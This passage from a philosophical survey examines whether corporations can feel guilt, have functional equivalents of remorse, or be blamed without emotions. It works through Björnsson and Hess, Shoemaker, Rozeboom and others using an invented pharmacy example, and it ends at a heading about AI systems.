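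Gilbert (2002), in *Collective Guilt and Collective Guilt Feelings*, proposes that a group feels guilty when its members are jointly committed to feeling guilt as a body, and that their membership guilt alone is not enough. The pharmacy's employees might all feel sick in private without being jointly committed in this way. They would come closer if they met, agreed that "we" had done something terrible, and committed together to treating it that way. An employee who later joked about the woman would then be letting the others down, and they would have standing to tell him so.

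Gilbert gives two replies to the objection that a joint commitment is not a feeling. First, the commitment may cause its members to feel pangs of guilt. Since these pangs arise from a commitment to feel guilt as a body, she suggests that they could count as a way in which the group's guilt is felt. Second, as Rich reports, she holds that even in individuals emotions do not require any particular sensation. People can be sad or resentful without a pang. This is plausible for a woman who has resented her brother for years but feels nothing in particular about him most of the time. But she is capable of feeling her resentment, and Sepinwall can reply that the company lacks this capacity.

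Gilbert also uses "collective guilt" to mean that a group is to blame, rather than that it feels guilty. Held (2011), in a comment on Gilbert's *Foundations and Consequences of Collective Moral Responsibility*, explains that on Gilbert's view, "we" are to blame implies neither that I am to blame nor that I am innocent. The pharmacy company could be to blame while the driver or the chief executive is not, so Gilbert's theory does not by itself support blaming executives for whatever their company does.

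Joint commitment fits a small firm better than a multinational, where most employees will never meet and have not committed to feeling anything together. In *Participant reactive attitudes and collective responsibility*, Deborah Tollefsen (2003) instead starts from how people actually hold each other responsible, a strategy she borrows from Strawson. She argues that the framework of resentment, gratitude and forgiveness extends to groups, and that this justifies holding them responsible without first settling the metaphysics.

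Tollefsen also considers the emotions that members feel on behalf of their group. Björnsson and Hess cite her for the possibility that members might jointly intend to feel remorse, but also among those who doubt that collectives themselves can feel guilt. It may be enough for Tollefsen's purposes that employees feel the emotions and outsiders respond to the company in the usual ways.

Strawson's framework exempts anyone impervious to guilt, though, so an appeal to ordinary practice helps Tollefsen only if companies are not exempt. Sepinwall thinks they are exempt. In her chapter, she quotes Tollefsen's warning that people could not have relationships with corporations without responding to them emotionally. Sepinwall agrees, but thinks it would be good not to have such relationships.

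Rich defends corporate emotions more literally than Tollefsen does. Her Oxford doctoral thesis builds on Peter French's view that a company acts when its people act in line with its decision procedures. When the accounts committee votes under the company's rules, for example, the company decides. French once thought this was enough for moral agency, but he later decided that a moral agent must also be able to care about the moral quality of what it does. He suggested that company procedures could turn an employee's apology into corporate regret even if nobody at the company felt any. Rich rejects this because people would regard a president's apology as fake if they knew the president felt no remorse for what the country had done.

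In Rich's view, a company acquires emotions from the people who act for it, much as it acquires knowledge. She imagines an advertising employee who feels private revulsion while making a sleazy beer advertisement. Her revulsion is not the company's, but if she expresses it at a meeting and the team discusses it, it becomes part of the company's moral sense, even if the team makes the advertisement anyway. The emotion must also concern the company's business. A chief executive who punches a manager for sleeping with her husband is expressing only her own anger, but if she berates an employee for falling below the company's standards, the anger is probably the company's as well.

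On this account, the driver's sickness at the pharmacy company would stay private. But suppose the sleepless committee member told the board how guilty she felt, and the directors came to share her guilt and voted to compensate the woman because of it. Rich could then say the company felt guilty. One person's emotion is sometimes enough if she has authority to act for the company, although Rich thinks several people usually need to share an emotion before it has much intensity at the corporate level.

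Larry May denies that feelings and scruples can pass from members to a company in this way. He accepts that directors may vote according to conscience, but thinks a business is built to register only what serves its goals, so conscience remains with each director. Rich answers that people use their consciences all the time to work out how to pursue their goals decently. If a vote can carry the directors' financial judgment into the company's decision, she sees no reason it cannot carry their moral judgment too.

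### Whose guilt is it?

Björnsson and Hess raise an objection that applies to all attempts to find a company's guilt in its employees. A collective that is an agent in its own right must itself have beliefs and intentions, and it is not enough that its members have them. Likewise, if full moral agency requires guilt, the collective must have guilt of its own. LeBar similarly asks whether corporations belong to the moral community as collective agents and not as a function of their individual members. The driver feels guilty about what the company did, but this does not make his guilt the company's, just as a mother can be ashamed of her son's crime when he feels no shame.

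The argument that companies are agents makes this objection harder to avoid. The pharmacy company seemed to have a mind of its own partly because it decided to stop supplying the insulin when every committee member would have continued. Björnsson and Hess hold that a company's commitments are distinct from its members' even when the two agree. Anyone who relies on this separation to show that the company can make its own decisions cannot assume without argument that the employees' feelings belong to the company.

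Rich compares corporate emotion to scoring in football, where a player kicks the ball but the team scores the goal. A team can score this way because the rules of the game define what counts as a goal, but a rule can't give a team feelings. If a club adopted a rule that the team has a toothache whenever the goalkeeper has one, only the goalkeeper would be in pain.

The employees who feel guilty may also not be the ones most at fault. In Rich's advertising example, the woman who objected feels revulsion, and the colleagues who overruled her may feel none. At the pharmacy company, the most conscientious member of the committee lies awake, while a director who never thought about late payers may feel no guilt. If blaming the company works by making its people feel bad, it will hurt the people who already take the wrong seriously the most.

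Gilbert can reply that the pangs she describes are not just private reactions to the company's conduct, because they result from a commitment to feel guilt as a body, and "we" are the ones who feel guilty. She might add that it is a mistake to look for a further mind, beyond those of the group's members, that ought to feel something too. But the cause of a feeling does not determine whose feeling it is. Petersson, in *Collective Guilt Feelings*, argues that groups as such cannot feel guilty in the morally relevant sense, although individuals can feel guilt in a distinctively collective way. The call handler might feel guilty as one of "us" about what "we" did. This preserves much of what is attractive in Gilbert's view, but the call handler is still the one who feels the guilt.

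It is also unclear whether innocent employees should feel guilty. Yang, in *How Is Vicarious Feeling Possible*, ties guilt to personal responsibility and thinks that indignation or outrage is the fitting response to harm done by one's group. If Yang and Arendt are right, the driver should be angry with his employer, and any corporate guilt that depended on his feeling guilty would rest on a mistake. Gilbert would disagree, because the driver belongs to the "we" who did it. Sepinwall has reason to hope that Gilbert is right, since her plan to blame executives who are not at fault only works if innocent people can appropriately feel guilty. Membership guilt may therefore support Sepinwall's case for blaming executives more than it supports the claim that the company itself can feel.

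Rich could answer the ownership objection by pointing out that people do not apply it to knowledge, so applying it to guilt may seem arbitrary. Although a company has no eyes or memory of its own, it knows its sales figures if its accountants know them and it acts on them. But a company can count as knowing something because the information guides its decisions, whether or not knowing it feels like anything. By the same reasoning, a company whose employees' distress led it to admit the wrong and compensate the victim could have functional guilt, though it would not follow that the company felt anything.

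Rich does not think this should matter much. She favours a theory on which what matters most in an emotion is how the agent evaluates what has happened, though bodily pangs often accompany it. But if that is right, the company can do without its employees' pangs as long as it evaluates its own conduct. It might do so through its own procedures, as it forms its other commitments. This is closer to Björnsson and Hess's position than to the idea that a company feels through its people. It also abandons the claim Sepinwall set out to deny, that a corporation can feel guilt.

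## The reply that corporations can have functional guilt

Björnsson and Hess argue that a company that feels nothing can still have everything about guilt that a responsible agent needs. They do not look for this guilt in the feelings of its employees. Instead, they describe a mental state by what it does, then argue that responsible agency requires only a state that does the same things and that an organisation can have such a state. They apply this method first to beliefs and intentions, and then to guilt and indignation.

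Björnsson and Hess therefore conclude that if a company can have beliefs and aims of its own, it can also have a counterpart of guilt. Anyone who accepts that companies can have beliefs and aims but denies that they can have this counterpart has to explain why the method works for beliefs but not for guilt. Baddorf avoids this challenge because he denies that companies have minds. Björnsson and Hess acknowledge that readers who find corporate guilt absurd might take the argument as a reason to reject corporate agency too.

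### Commitments that belong to the company

Their example is Acme, an invented manufacturer of industrial chemicals that aims to make a profit and to be environmentally responsible. Its board has to decide whether to start making steel additives. The directors are supposed to vote for what Acme should do, given its goals and what they know about the market, rather than for what they would personally like. A director who cares deeply about rivers may vote to drop an environmental safeguard because she can see that Acme ranks profit above it. The staff then carry out the plan, including those who think it is a mistake.

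A company can also reach a position that nobody chose. Junior staff often prepare the proposals that a board considers, so a board of environmentalists might approve a polluting plan because they never saw the cleaner one. Working habits can shift gradually until they amount to a new policy.

Björnsson and Hess conclude that Acme's commitments function as beliefs, desires and intentions, because they respond to evidence and guide what Acme does. They also conclude that the commitments form a reasonably coherent whole, so that Acme weighs one against the other when two of them conflict, and that the commitments are Acme's own, because they govern what its staff do at work whether or not the staff share them. These conclusions don't depend on List and Pettit's voting paradox, since it is enough that people regularly carry out policies they disagree with.

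Björnsson and Hess argue that Acme can be responsible for its actions even if its members control it. They compare it to a person, whose decisions depend on events in her brain that she does not direct one by one. She is still responsible as long as her values and reasoning normally shape those events. Similarly, Acme is responsible as long as its commitments reliably shape what its members do. This condition can fail because employees, unlike brain cells, have plans of their own. If a chief executive ignores every policy and does as he likes, his company may have no real commitments, and he alone may be to blame.

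### The profiles of indignation and guilt

Björnsson and Hess then list the features of indignation and guilt that might matter to moral agency.

| | Indignation | Guilt |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Someone else is to blame for something bad, because they showed ill will or too little regard | One is oneself to blame for something bad, for the same reason |
| Attention | Focuses on the other's responsibility | Focuses on one's own responsibility |
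| Emotional reaction | Anger, with a readiness for aggressive action | Sadness and regret, perhaps with anger at oneself, and a readiness to submit |
| Holding responsible | Expressing the anger, keeping one's distance, punishing | Expressing regret, accepting harsh treatment, compensating victims, doing penance |
| Change | Eases if the wrongdoer shows guilt and a willingness to change, and escalates if not | Changing one's ways to respect the value one ignored, and showing that one is willing to |
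| Directness | Seems justified by the wrong, and is not just a tactic | Seems justified by the wrong, and is not just a tactic |

The two profiles fit together because guilt provides what indignant people demand. This explains why indignation can seem misplaced when its target is incapable of guilt.

The lists are not definitions. Björnsson and Hess use "moral equivalent" of guilt to mean a state that has every feature of guilt that moral agency requires, though it may differ from guilt in other respects.

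### The pharmacy company finds that it did wrong

Suppose the hospital asks the pharmacy company why a patient with diabetes had no insulin. An inquiry finds that the accounts committee assumed she could get it elsewhere, although nobody had asked her. The board votes to accept that the company wronged her by caring too little about her safety. The company now believes that it is to blame, not just that it caused an injury. One director may have voted this way on legal advice, and another to end the meeting. On Björnsson and Hess's account, these private reasons don't affect what the company believes. The belief is the company's because its staff now act on it, including those who disagree.

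A company pays attention to something by gathering information about it and giving that information to the people who decide. The board asks for a list of every customer whose deliveries the committee has stopped, and discusses the inquiry's findings each month. The chair may find this tedious. The attention is not only hers, because the item stays on the agenda for her successor if she resigns.

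Sadness has no obvious corporate counterpart, but companies can behave in the ways that go with it. When Acme concludes that its new production line has polluted a river, it reprimands the managers who designed the line and becomes almost obsequious about other environmental matters. The pharmacy company could likewise reprimand the managers behind the late-payment rule and start deferring to patients' groups. The person who delivers the reprimand need not be angry, because he is acting on the company's finding and through its disciplinary procedure, whereas if he shouted at a colleague he disliked, the anger would be his own.

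The company then holds itself responsible. It admits its fault to the woman and in public, accepts harsh press coverage without retaliating, pays her hospital bill and gives money to a diabetes charity as a kind of penance. The board authorises these payments from the company's budget. If the chief executive sent the woman a personal cheque, this would express the chief executive's guilt and not the company's.

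Lastly, the company changes its ways. A new rule requires a pharmacist to speak to the customer before anyone cuts off a life-sustaining medicine. Staff also change in ways that no rule requires. A call handler starts asking late payers how much medicine they have left, her colleagues copy her, and their managers encourage it. Björnsson and Hess describe a similar gradual change at Acme, where the public outcry makes employees more careful without anyone setting out to reform the company. Ten years later, call handlers still ask the question, even if everyone who remembers the woman has left.

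All this could happen even if nobody at the company felt guilty, or even thought the company had done wrong. It is strange to suppose that a company could be sorry for something everyone in it considers blameless, and its remorse would probably not last long. Björnsson and Hess agree that a company's guilt is normally deeper when its members share the relevant dispositions, but they think it can be robust enough when they don't.

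Björnsson and Hess also respond to the objection that the real target of blame is the board or the chief executive, since an angry letter achieves little until it reaches them. They answer that criticism of a person also achieves little until it reaches the parts of her mind that evaluate and decide, and nobody concludes that those parts are to blame instead of her. The executives may be to blame as well, just as two people who act together can both be to blame.

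Acme can also become indignant. A competitor, B-Corp, had publicly accused it of polluting the river. When a fuller investigation shows that the pollution came from B-Corp's own plant, Acme withdraws its apologies, publishes the evidence and considers how to retaliate. Its proposals become harsher as B-Corp denies everything. LeBar (2019), in *Corporations, Moral Agency, and Reactive Attitudes*, objects that members of the moral community also feel indignant about wrongs done to strangers, as someone might when reading about Robert Mugabe's rule in Zimbabwe. He finds it hard to imagine a corporate equivalent. But a company could stop buying from a supplier because it mistreats its workers, say so publicly, and resume only when the supplier reforms. This response would have most of the profile of indignation, although the company was not the victim.

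### Whether the missing feeling matters

One objection is that a company could have this whole profile and still feel no pain. Björnsson and Hess consider three reasons this might matter. One is that guilt is by nature a feeling. They can grant this because they claim only that corporations can have a moral equivalent of guilt.

Another objection is that the feeling of guilt is what makes a person stop calculating his own advantage and think about his victim. Russell compares people without moral emotions to people who cannot feel fear and so understand danger only in theory. Björnsson and Hess reply that a company can achieve the same effect without the feeling. It keeps its staff focused on profit through policies, training, promotions and penalties, and it can use the same means to keep them focused on whom it has harmed. It can also hire people with good moral judgement and give them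 authority.

This reply is good on motivation. Airline pilots follow checklists whether or not they feel afraid, and they are safer as a result. The reply is less convincing about noticing wrongs, because a checklist covers only the dangers its writers foresaw. The company will depend on employees to recognise a new kind of wrong, and they may recognise it because they feel guilt and sympathy. So the reply shows that the company itself need not have these feelings, but it doesn't show that a company could manage without people who have them.

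The third reason is that indignation is partly a wish for the wrongdoer to suffer, and this wish goes unsatisfied if the wrongdoer admits everything and feels fine. Björnsson and Hess deny that an agent must be able to feel pain to be a proper target of indignation. They also suggest that pain satisfies indignation because it is disruptive and unwanted, and that a company with functional guilt goes through something similar. As the company tries to change its values, the change conflicts with habits and plans built on the old ones. At the pharmacy, the new rule might clash with the accounts department's targets and a loan agreement that assumes quick collection of debts.

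This second suggestion is weaker. Replacing the company's computer system would also be disruptive and unwanted, but nobody would say that the company had suffered. The woman's family might be glad to see the company in turmoil, but if they learned that only the staff were having a bad time, they would have reason to wonder whether the turmoil had hurt the company they were angry at.

LeBar argues that feeling matters to the person who receives an apology, whereas Björnsson and Hess ask what it adds to the agent who has it. When Mitsubishi executives apologised in person to James Murphy, whom the company had used as a forced labourer in the Second World War, he was satisfied partly by how much feeling they showed. LeBar doubts that a merely functional equivalent could have replaced that feeling.

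LeBar's solution builds on a suggestion by French. A company's procedures might include "conversion rules", under which certain statements by authorised employees count as expressions of the company's own attitudes. The executives' remorse then counts as Mitsubishi's because Mitsubishi appointed them to express it. LeBar presents this as a point about how people interpret and ascribe attitudes, not about metaphysics, so he is not committed to saying that an appointment can make a company feel remorse. Björnsson and Hess could accept most of this and say that a company that recognises its wrong has good reason to send someone who will feel remorse, because the victim needs this.

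### Functional guilt and compliance routines

Another objection is that the functional profile is too easy to satisfy. Suppose the pharmacy company buys a complaints program that works much like a thermostat, which turns on the heating when it detects that a room is cold. Whenever a clerk enters the code for a harmed customer, the program sends an apology, issues a payment and adds a warning to the rule involved. It produces an admission, a repair and a reform of sorts. If this is functional guilt, then functional guilt seems too trivial to make anything blameworthy.

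Björnsson and Hess's account provides a basis for an answer. They criticise Bill Wringe, who also defends corporate remorse, for relying too much on what groups do, such as compensating victims and expressing regret. They think the structures that produce this behaviour also matter. A belief has to be part of a system that responds to evidence, and a company's guilt is its own partly because it interacts with the company's other commitments.

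The complaints program fails on both counts. It would send the same apology if the customer had made the story up, whereas Acme takes back its apologies when it learns that B-Corp polluted the river. The program also could not connect the woman's injury with anything that has no complaint code. The board, by contrast, might realise that a bonus for collecting debts quickly had encouraged the committee to cut people off, and abolish the bonus.

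There is no sharp line between the two, however, and some real compliance departments may be closer to the program than to Acme, so an apology and a payment are poor evidence of functional guilt. Björnsson and Hess accept that companies have the necessary mechanisms to different degrees and that some lack them. They add that getting angry with a company that lacks them can make strategic sense, because public pressure may lead it to develop them. This is a reason to criticise the company, but it does not show that the company was blameworthy for what it did before it had them.

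### Which arguments for the emotion requirement it answers

The appeal to functional guilt is most effective against the argument from communication. The pharmacy company has given the kind of acknowledgement that Darwall describes, but others who make this argument want more. Sepinwall wants blame to hurt. Shoemaker, who starts from what people need before they can forgive, wants the wrongdoer to appreciate the injury from the victim's point of view.

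The reply succeeds against the argument from understanding if emotions only alert an agent to moral reasons. A company is even better off than the colour-blind driver, because it can ask people who see the colours. But on the stronger sentimentalist view, feeling is part of understanding, so the company can consult people who understand the wrong but does not understand it itself. Björnsson and Hess would say that a company can draw on human thinking without giving up its own point of view. This is plausible for sales figures, which anyone can use without having collected them, but the sentimentalist disputes that it holds for the seriousness of an injury.

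The argument from desert requires felt guilt. Björnsson and Hess cannot meet that requirement, so they have to reject it. They can do so consistently, since they think an agent with the right abilities to notice and respond to its wrongs is already a proper target of indignation. But this means denying Carlsson's account of blameworthiness, and their description of Acme gives him no reason to abandon that account.

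### Sincere and strategic apologies

The last feature of the profile is that the guilt must be at least partly direct. Many people doubt that any company's guilt meets this condition, because they suspect that companies apologise only to protect their reputations, even when compensation and reform follow.

Björnsson and Hess reply that Acme's response should be judged by what triggers it now. If Acme apologises whenever it finds that it has done wrong, without first working out whether an apology would benefit it, then its recognition of the wrong triggers the response, even if it first adopted its policy of admitting faults because that was good for business. They point out that human guilt may also have evolved because it was useful to our ancestors, and nobody thinks that this makes every human apology a tactic. It also doesn't matter if Acme's publicists choose the wording with its image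 in mind, since people take care over how their apologies sound too.

Shoemaker is not persuaded. He prints an objection from Björnsson, who imagines BP answering an angry letter about the oil spill. BP admits that it gave too little thought to safety, brings in independent experts, promises to repair the damage and holds regular meetings to consider what it should have done differently. Björnsson thinks the letter writer could let go of his anger if he became convinced that BP was not just trying to get rid of him. Shoemaker answers that in human exchanges such acts are only signs of the emotional acknowledgement people want. If he began to doubt BP's sincerity, he says, there would be "nothing to find out", because all the facts about what BP had decided and done would already be known and there would be no feeling behind them.

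Recent work suggests that whether a company's apology is sincere is a question evidence can answer. According to *Corporate Sincerity* (Rozeboom 2025), a company is sincere when it means people to take its words or actions as expressing certain values, and those values, as they function in its decisions, guide what it says or does. Suppose two pharmacy companies send injured customers the same letter of apology. The first has a practice of telling people when it has wronged them, and sends the letter even though its lawyers warn that it will help the customers sue. The second sends the letter because a newspaper has called, and has never written to three other customers whose injuries the press did not report. Minutes, emails and the treatment of those three customers would show which company's apology was sincere.

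Rozeboom's examples show how people already look for this kind of evidence. The American retailer Hobby Lobby asked for an exemption from paying for some contraception for its employees, which it said conflicted with its religious principles. Its defenders pointed to its donations to religious charities and its practice of closing on Sundays. Critics pointed to its smuggling of historical artefacts from Iraq, which was hard to reconcile with the biblical rule against theft. Starbucks runs Pride Month campaigns and has lobbied for same-sex marriage legislation, but critics accuse it of neglecting its part-time LGBTQ employees. In both cases, critics asked whether the company also acted on its professed values when doing so was costly or when few people would notice.

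Rozeboom, in *Corporate Moral Credit*, allows that a company can pass this test while also caring about its profits, as long as it is directly concerned for the people its actions affect. He compares two people who help a stranger. Carey does it because she cares about the stranger, while Charity simply enjoys helping. Charity is not being strategic, but she deserves less credit. A pharmacy company that compensated people only because it prided itself on a tidy complaints record would be like Charity. To be like Carey, it would need procedures that gave weight to customers' safety for the customers' own sake. Rozeboom thinks companies can have such procedures without feeling anything, but takes no position on how many do.

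Shoemaker could reply that all this shows a company's policies, not whether it is really sorry. Whether a company's apology can be sincere may depend on what the company claims in it. "We were wrong to stop your insulin, and we will pay for the harm" expresses a judgement and a commitment, and a company can be sincere about both. "We are heartbroken" reports a feeling. If the company has no feelings, that statement is false however well the company behaves, unless "we" refers to the people who work there.

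Shoemaker concedes that sincerity may matter more than the feeling that usually signals it. He draws on Robert Frank's theory that emotions such as remorse are commitment devices, which show that people will stand by certain values even against their short-term interests. A company's substitute could be a costly response that starts automatically whenever it does wrong, regardless of the effect on profits. The cost would have to be too large to dismiss as an ordinary business expense. Shoemaker thinks that such a device could give companies a functional equivalent of remorse, and with it some accountability, but that companies do not have such a device now.

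However, what makes the device convincing also makes it more like the complaints program. If the company cannot stop the payments, they show that it bound itself in advance, but not that it understands what it did to this woman. To judge whether it understands, someone would still have to look at how the company investigated her case and what it changed as a result.

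## Holding corporations responsible without emotions

Some philosophers accept that companies feel nothing but still hold them responsible for what they do. They need an account of responsibility that does not depend on the company's feelings, and they disagree about how much of ordinary blame it can preserve.

### Shoemaker's paradox

Shoemaker thinks the public's failure to find a target for its anger at BP reveals a paradox. People could be angry with BP's chief executive or its press officers, but these are human beings, so blaming them raises no special difficulty. Shoemaker focuses on what he calls the pure case, in which a company does wrong through a decision that no member endorsed and no individual is to blame for. The pharmacy case is pure if nobody was at fault for writing the rule on late payers.

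Pettit begins *Responsibility incorporated* (2007) with the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in March 1987, drowning nearly two hundred people. The official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company that ran it, but the courts did not identify any individual seriously enough at fault.

Pettit holds that an agent acts freely if it acts on reasons it finds compelling and can exchange reasons with others without coercion or manipulation. A company that reasons from its own past judgments can meet this standard, so it seems blameworthy when it does wrong. The paradox arises because McKenna argues that anger is a message only an agent with emotions can understand, so a company without emotions seems impossible to blame even when it is blameworthy.

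Shoemaker argues that functional guilt is not a good enough answer to anger to remove the paradox. Suppose a friend promises to help him move house and doesn't turn up. The friend could admit his fault, apologise, pay for the inconvenience or resolve to keep his promises in future. According to psychological studies Shoemaker cites, each of these makes forgiveness more likely, but sincere remorse predicts it far better. If Shoemaker learned that the friend had faked his remorse, he would probably take back his forgiveness, even if he kept the money. He concludes that people value apologies and payments mainly as signs of remorse.

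Even if Björnsson and Hess are right about the pain of guilt, Shoemaker thinks nothing could replace remorse, because it is not a means to anything. The friend felt no pain when he stayed at home. It hurts him later only because he now sees the loss through the eyes of the person he let down, which is what the angry person wanted. The pharmacy company could collect every fact about the woman's days in hospital, but it could not feel what those days were like for her.

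This argument relies on studies of how people forgive other people. Remorseful people are more likely to change, so remorse may predict forgiveness partly because it is good evidence that the wrong won't happen again. If so, a company could offer other evidence of that. Shoemaker seems to recognize this, since he concedes that an automatic and costly response might do for a company what remorse does for a person.

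### Three kinds of responsibility

One way to resolve the paradox is to say that all blame is protest, and that protest does not require its target to have feelings. For example, a slave can appropriately protest against a slaveholder who is merely amused by his anger.

Shoemaker agrees that some blame is protest, but denies that all of it is. People also blame those who love them but have let them down through weakness. Someone who loves you already accepts that you matter, so there is no insult to protest. And if the slave's anger did make the slaveholder see with horror what he had done, most people would feel that the blame had achieved more than protest. Shoemaker infers that there are several kinds of blame, and that each goes with a different kind of responsibility.

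| Kind of responsibility | What others assess | Ability required | Fitting responses | Does a corporation have it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Character | Caring about things, or having commitments | Admiration, disdain | Partly, since it has lasting commitments but no emotional cares |
| Answerability | Judgement | Weighing reasons and deciding on the basis of them | Pride and regret, approval and disapproval | Yes |
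| Accountability | Regard for others | Empathy, or seeing and feeling other people's interests as they do | Gratitude, anger | No |

Shoemaker developed this scheme to explain why people have mixed reactions to some human beings, not to deal with companies. A man with a mild intellectual disability may have ordinary empathy, so that anger at his unkindness is fitting, but find it hard to weigh abstract reasons. A woman with a certain form of depression may have great regard for others, though much of what she does doesn't reflect what she cares about. Shoemaker thinks each of them is fully responsible in some ways and not in others, rather than partly responsible overall.

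The diabetic woman's family can therefore ask the pharmacy company, "Why did you do that?", disapprove of its answer, and protest. Shoemaker even allows that the company can have a functional equivalent of regret, because regretting a decision means judging it a poor one and being inclined to change one's policy.

Shoemaker holds that an agent open to disapproval and protest is blameworthy in the answerability sense. But he also holds that people can protest without blaming anyone, as Sister Helen Prejean does when she leads candlelight vigils outside prisons to draw attention to executions. He therefore needs to explain how a protest against the pharmacy company differs from her vigils. His best answer is that the family are criticising a judgement that the company made and could have made differently, which treats the company as more than a cause of harm. However, Sepinwall could accept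 nearly all of this, because the blame she thinks companies cannot deserve is the kind that aims at guilt. Carlsson could accept it too, since he defends deserved guilt only as an account of accountability.

Angela Smith's *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2012) defends a unified account of responsibility against an earlier version of Shoemaker's scheme. If there is only one kind of responsibility, Shoemaker cannot resolve the paradox by saying that a company has one kind and lacks another.

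The scheme also affects praise. Suppose the pharmacy company sends free insulin to a customer who has lost her job. According to the table, she can approve of its decision, but gratitude would be as misplaced as anger. However, if companies can act out of goodwill without feeling anything, as Rozeboom thinks, they can also fail to show goodwill, and anger at BP could be a response to that failure.

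### Who has the authority to make a demand

Morrison, Mota and Wilhelm, in *Relationships, Authority, and Reasons*, want to keep resentment and indignation as well as disapproval. They begin with David Dao, a 69-year-old doctor who was seriously injured while being forcibly removed from a United Airlines flight in April 2017. The airline first tried to blame him, which made people much angrier. Its critics seem to have expected United to answer for itself, as they would expect a person to.

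The account builds on Darwall's idea of second-personal reasons, which McKenna also uses. A man who stops harassing a colleague only because he thinks harassment is bad in general has not recognised her authority to demand that he stop. For Morrison and colleagues, the ability to recognise such authority is what makes someone a moral agent. They set three conditions for a company:

- **Attitude:** other people must be able to form reactive attitudes, such as resentment, towards it.
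- **Address:** they must be able to start a dialogue with it by expressing those attitudes to it.
- **Authority:** it must be able to acknowledge their moral authority. This means treating them as sources of moral reasons, looking at its own conduct from their standpoint, and responding appropriately.

The second condition is demanding because a victim can speak directly to another person but can address a company only through a forum, such as a contact form, social media or a court. Together, these forums must be open to everyone the company might wrong, or to their representatives, so shareholder meetings alone are not enough. What people say there must also reach those who make the company's decisions. If the woman's letter to the pharmacy goes to a clerk who can only file it, she has not really addressed the company.

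To meet the authority condition, the company must give her letter weight because it comes from her, not just because she might sue. Morrison and colleagues think a company might do this by combining the moral judgements of its members. A varied board may understand her position better than any one director would. The board could conclude that guilt would be appropriate if the company were human. It could then admit the fault, make amends and adopt a new policy, all without the company feeling anything.

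Sepinwall would object that blame is supposed to hurt. Morrison and colleagues reply with Strawson's point that useful effects do not make resentment appropriate. If the pain of guilt is only a useful effect, its absence does not exempt a company from blame. They concede that Sepinwall has a strong argument if the wish to punish is part of blame itself. They reply to Shoemaker that nobody can look into another agent's mind to check whether an apology is sincere, so a credible signal is the most anyone can get from a person or a company. Shoemaker could answer that a person's signal at least points to a feeling. But if a company's sincerity depends on the values that guide its decisions, as Rozeboom thinks, its signal can point to those values.

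On this account, companies that meet the conditions can be fully blameworthy, although Morrison and colleagues do not claim that any company does. The account has a problem with companies that do not meet them. Morrison and colleagues imagine ImpactCo, a charity that runs good schools in poor countries and whose culture puts its own survival above all else. When it learns that a staff member has sexually abused pupils, it covers up the abuse to protect its work. Its culture allows it to consider the children only as a threat to its mission, so it cannot recognise their authority and is not a moral agent. ImpactCo itself is therefore not blameworthy, although a charity with a slightly better culture that did the same thing could be.

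Morrison and colleagues would say that ImpactCo can still be punished, since a company cannot avoid punishment by avoiding moral agency. They compare punishing a company to training a dog, which is reasonable even though the dog is not a moral agent. They also think that better policies could make ImpactCo a moral agent in future. Neither answer gives the children's families grounds to resent the charity for the cover-up. A better reply might be that ImpactCo is to blame for not building a different culture when it could have, but this works only if it met the conditions for moral agency at that time.

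### Borrowing moral understanding from members

In *Collective Agents as Moral Actors*, Hormio (2024) avoids this result by separating responsibility from moral agency. She thinks a moral agent must be able to feel the force of moral reasons, which a company cannot do. But a company can be what she calls a moral actor, something that can hold and express its own moral positions, and she argues that moral actors can be fully responsible.

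Hormio's example is Atlantis, an invented online retailer whose warehouse workers keep injuring their backs. By repeatedly failing to make the warehouses safer, Atlantis expresses the position that its workers' health matters little. No director has to hold this view personally. If each director votes for two areas to invest in, safety may lose out even though they all care about it. The workers who protest in the company car park are objecting to Atlantis's position, and Hormio thinks they are right to blame Atlantis for it. A message painted on a stone also displays a position, but Atlantis, unlike the stone, can respond to arguments because the people who work for it can.

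Hormio therefore requires emotions of a company's members rather than of the company itself. She rejects functional guilt as too mechanical, because a company's procedures will not cover a new kind of wrong, such as a form of online bullying that nobody has yet named, and someone has to feel that it matters. In her view, Atlantis could not be a moral actor if none of its members were moral agents.

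Critics may doubt that a company can be "fully responsible" when it borrows from its members the ability that makes people responsible. Hormio answers that the company's roles and culture shape how its members use this ability, so the resulting position belongs to the company. This is a good reason to hold ImpactCo responsible for its cover-up, but a weaker answer to the argument from desert. Hormio holds that an agent is responsible if it is a legitimate target of blame, and does not explain how an agent that cannot suffer could deserve to suffer.

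### Blaming companies as a bluff

Leffler, in *Zombies Incorporated*, goes further than Hormio and denies that companies have minds. A philosophical zombie is an imaginary being that is physically just like a person but has no experiences. Leffler thinks companies are similar, because they mimic agents without having any mental states that they could experience. (Carissa Véliz likewise calls algorithms "moral zombies".)

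Leffler's main argument concerns how people may treat companies. Suppose a president has to settle a wage dispute in which a pay rise would satisfy the workers' desires as much as extra investment would satisfy the companies', and nothing else is at stake. Leffler thinks it obvious that the workers' desires should count for more. Or suppose that a coal company and a man with a very polluting car do the same amount of damage to the climate, and both spread misinformation about it. The government may close the company down, but it may not kill the man. Leffler argues that this is because the company would not experience its own destruction.

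These examples show that companies have weaker claims to protection, but something with weak claims could still be blameworthy. Leffler accepts this and says his argument leaves the moral agency of companies "mostly untouched". He allows that a company with the right functional abilities might deserve praise or blame, but he thinks many real companies may lack the control or knowledge that blameworthiness requires.

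For these companies he recommends bluffing, which means blaming them even though they do not strictly deserve it. Parents sometimes do this when they tell a small child that he is to blame for eating a sweet he could not resist, because it helps him learn. Blaming a company gives people an outlet for their anger and puts pressure on its managers. It may even lead the company to set up offices that review its past conduct, making it more like a real moral agent.

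Bluffing replaces blameworthiness with something weaker, and Leffler does not claim otherwise. One difficulty is that people cannot resent at will. Morrison and colleagues explain that, for Darwall, the usefulness of resenting someone is the wrong kind of reason to resent them, just as the comfort of believing in God is the wrong kind of reason to believe that God exists. Someone who blames a company only because it is useful is pretending to be angry, whereas the people who boycotted the filling stations were really angry at BP.

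Usefulness is also a poor guide to how much blame a company should get. If one pharmacy company reforms whenever customers complain and another ignores them, blaming the first will do more good, even though the second treats its customers worse. Leffler could say that the second company should be punished instead, and he sees little wrong with punishing companies harshly. But the woman's family may want to know whether the company deserves their anger, and learning that their anger would be useful does not answer that question.

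## Whether the arguments count equally against AI systems

The premises of the basic argument are not equally well supported for AI systems and corporations. A corporation has no nervous system of its own, but it is made up of people who have been ill, frightened and sorry. An AI system is not made up of people, but it is less obvious that the system itself could never feel anything. These differences matter more to some arguments for the emotion requirement than to others.

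### Understanding harm without having felt it

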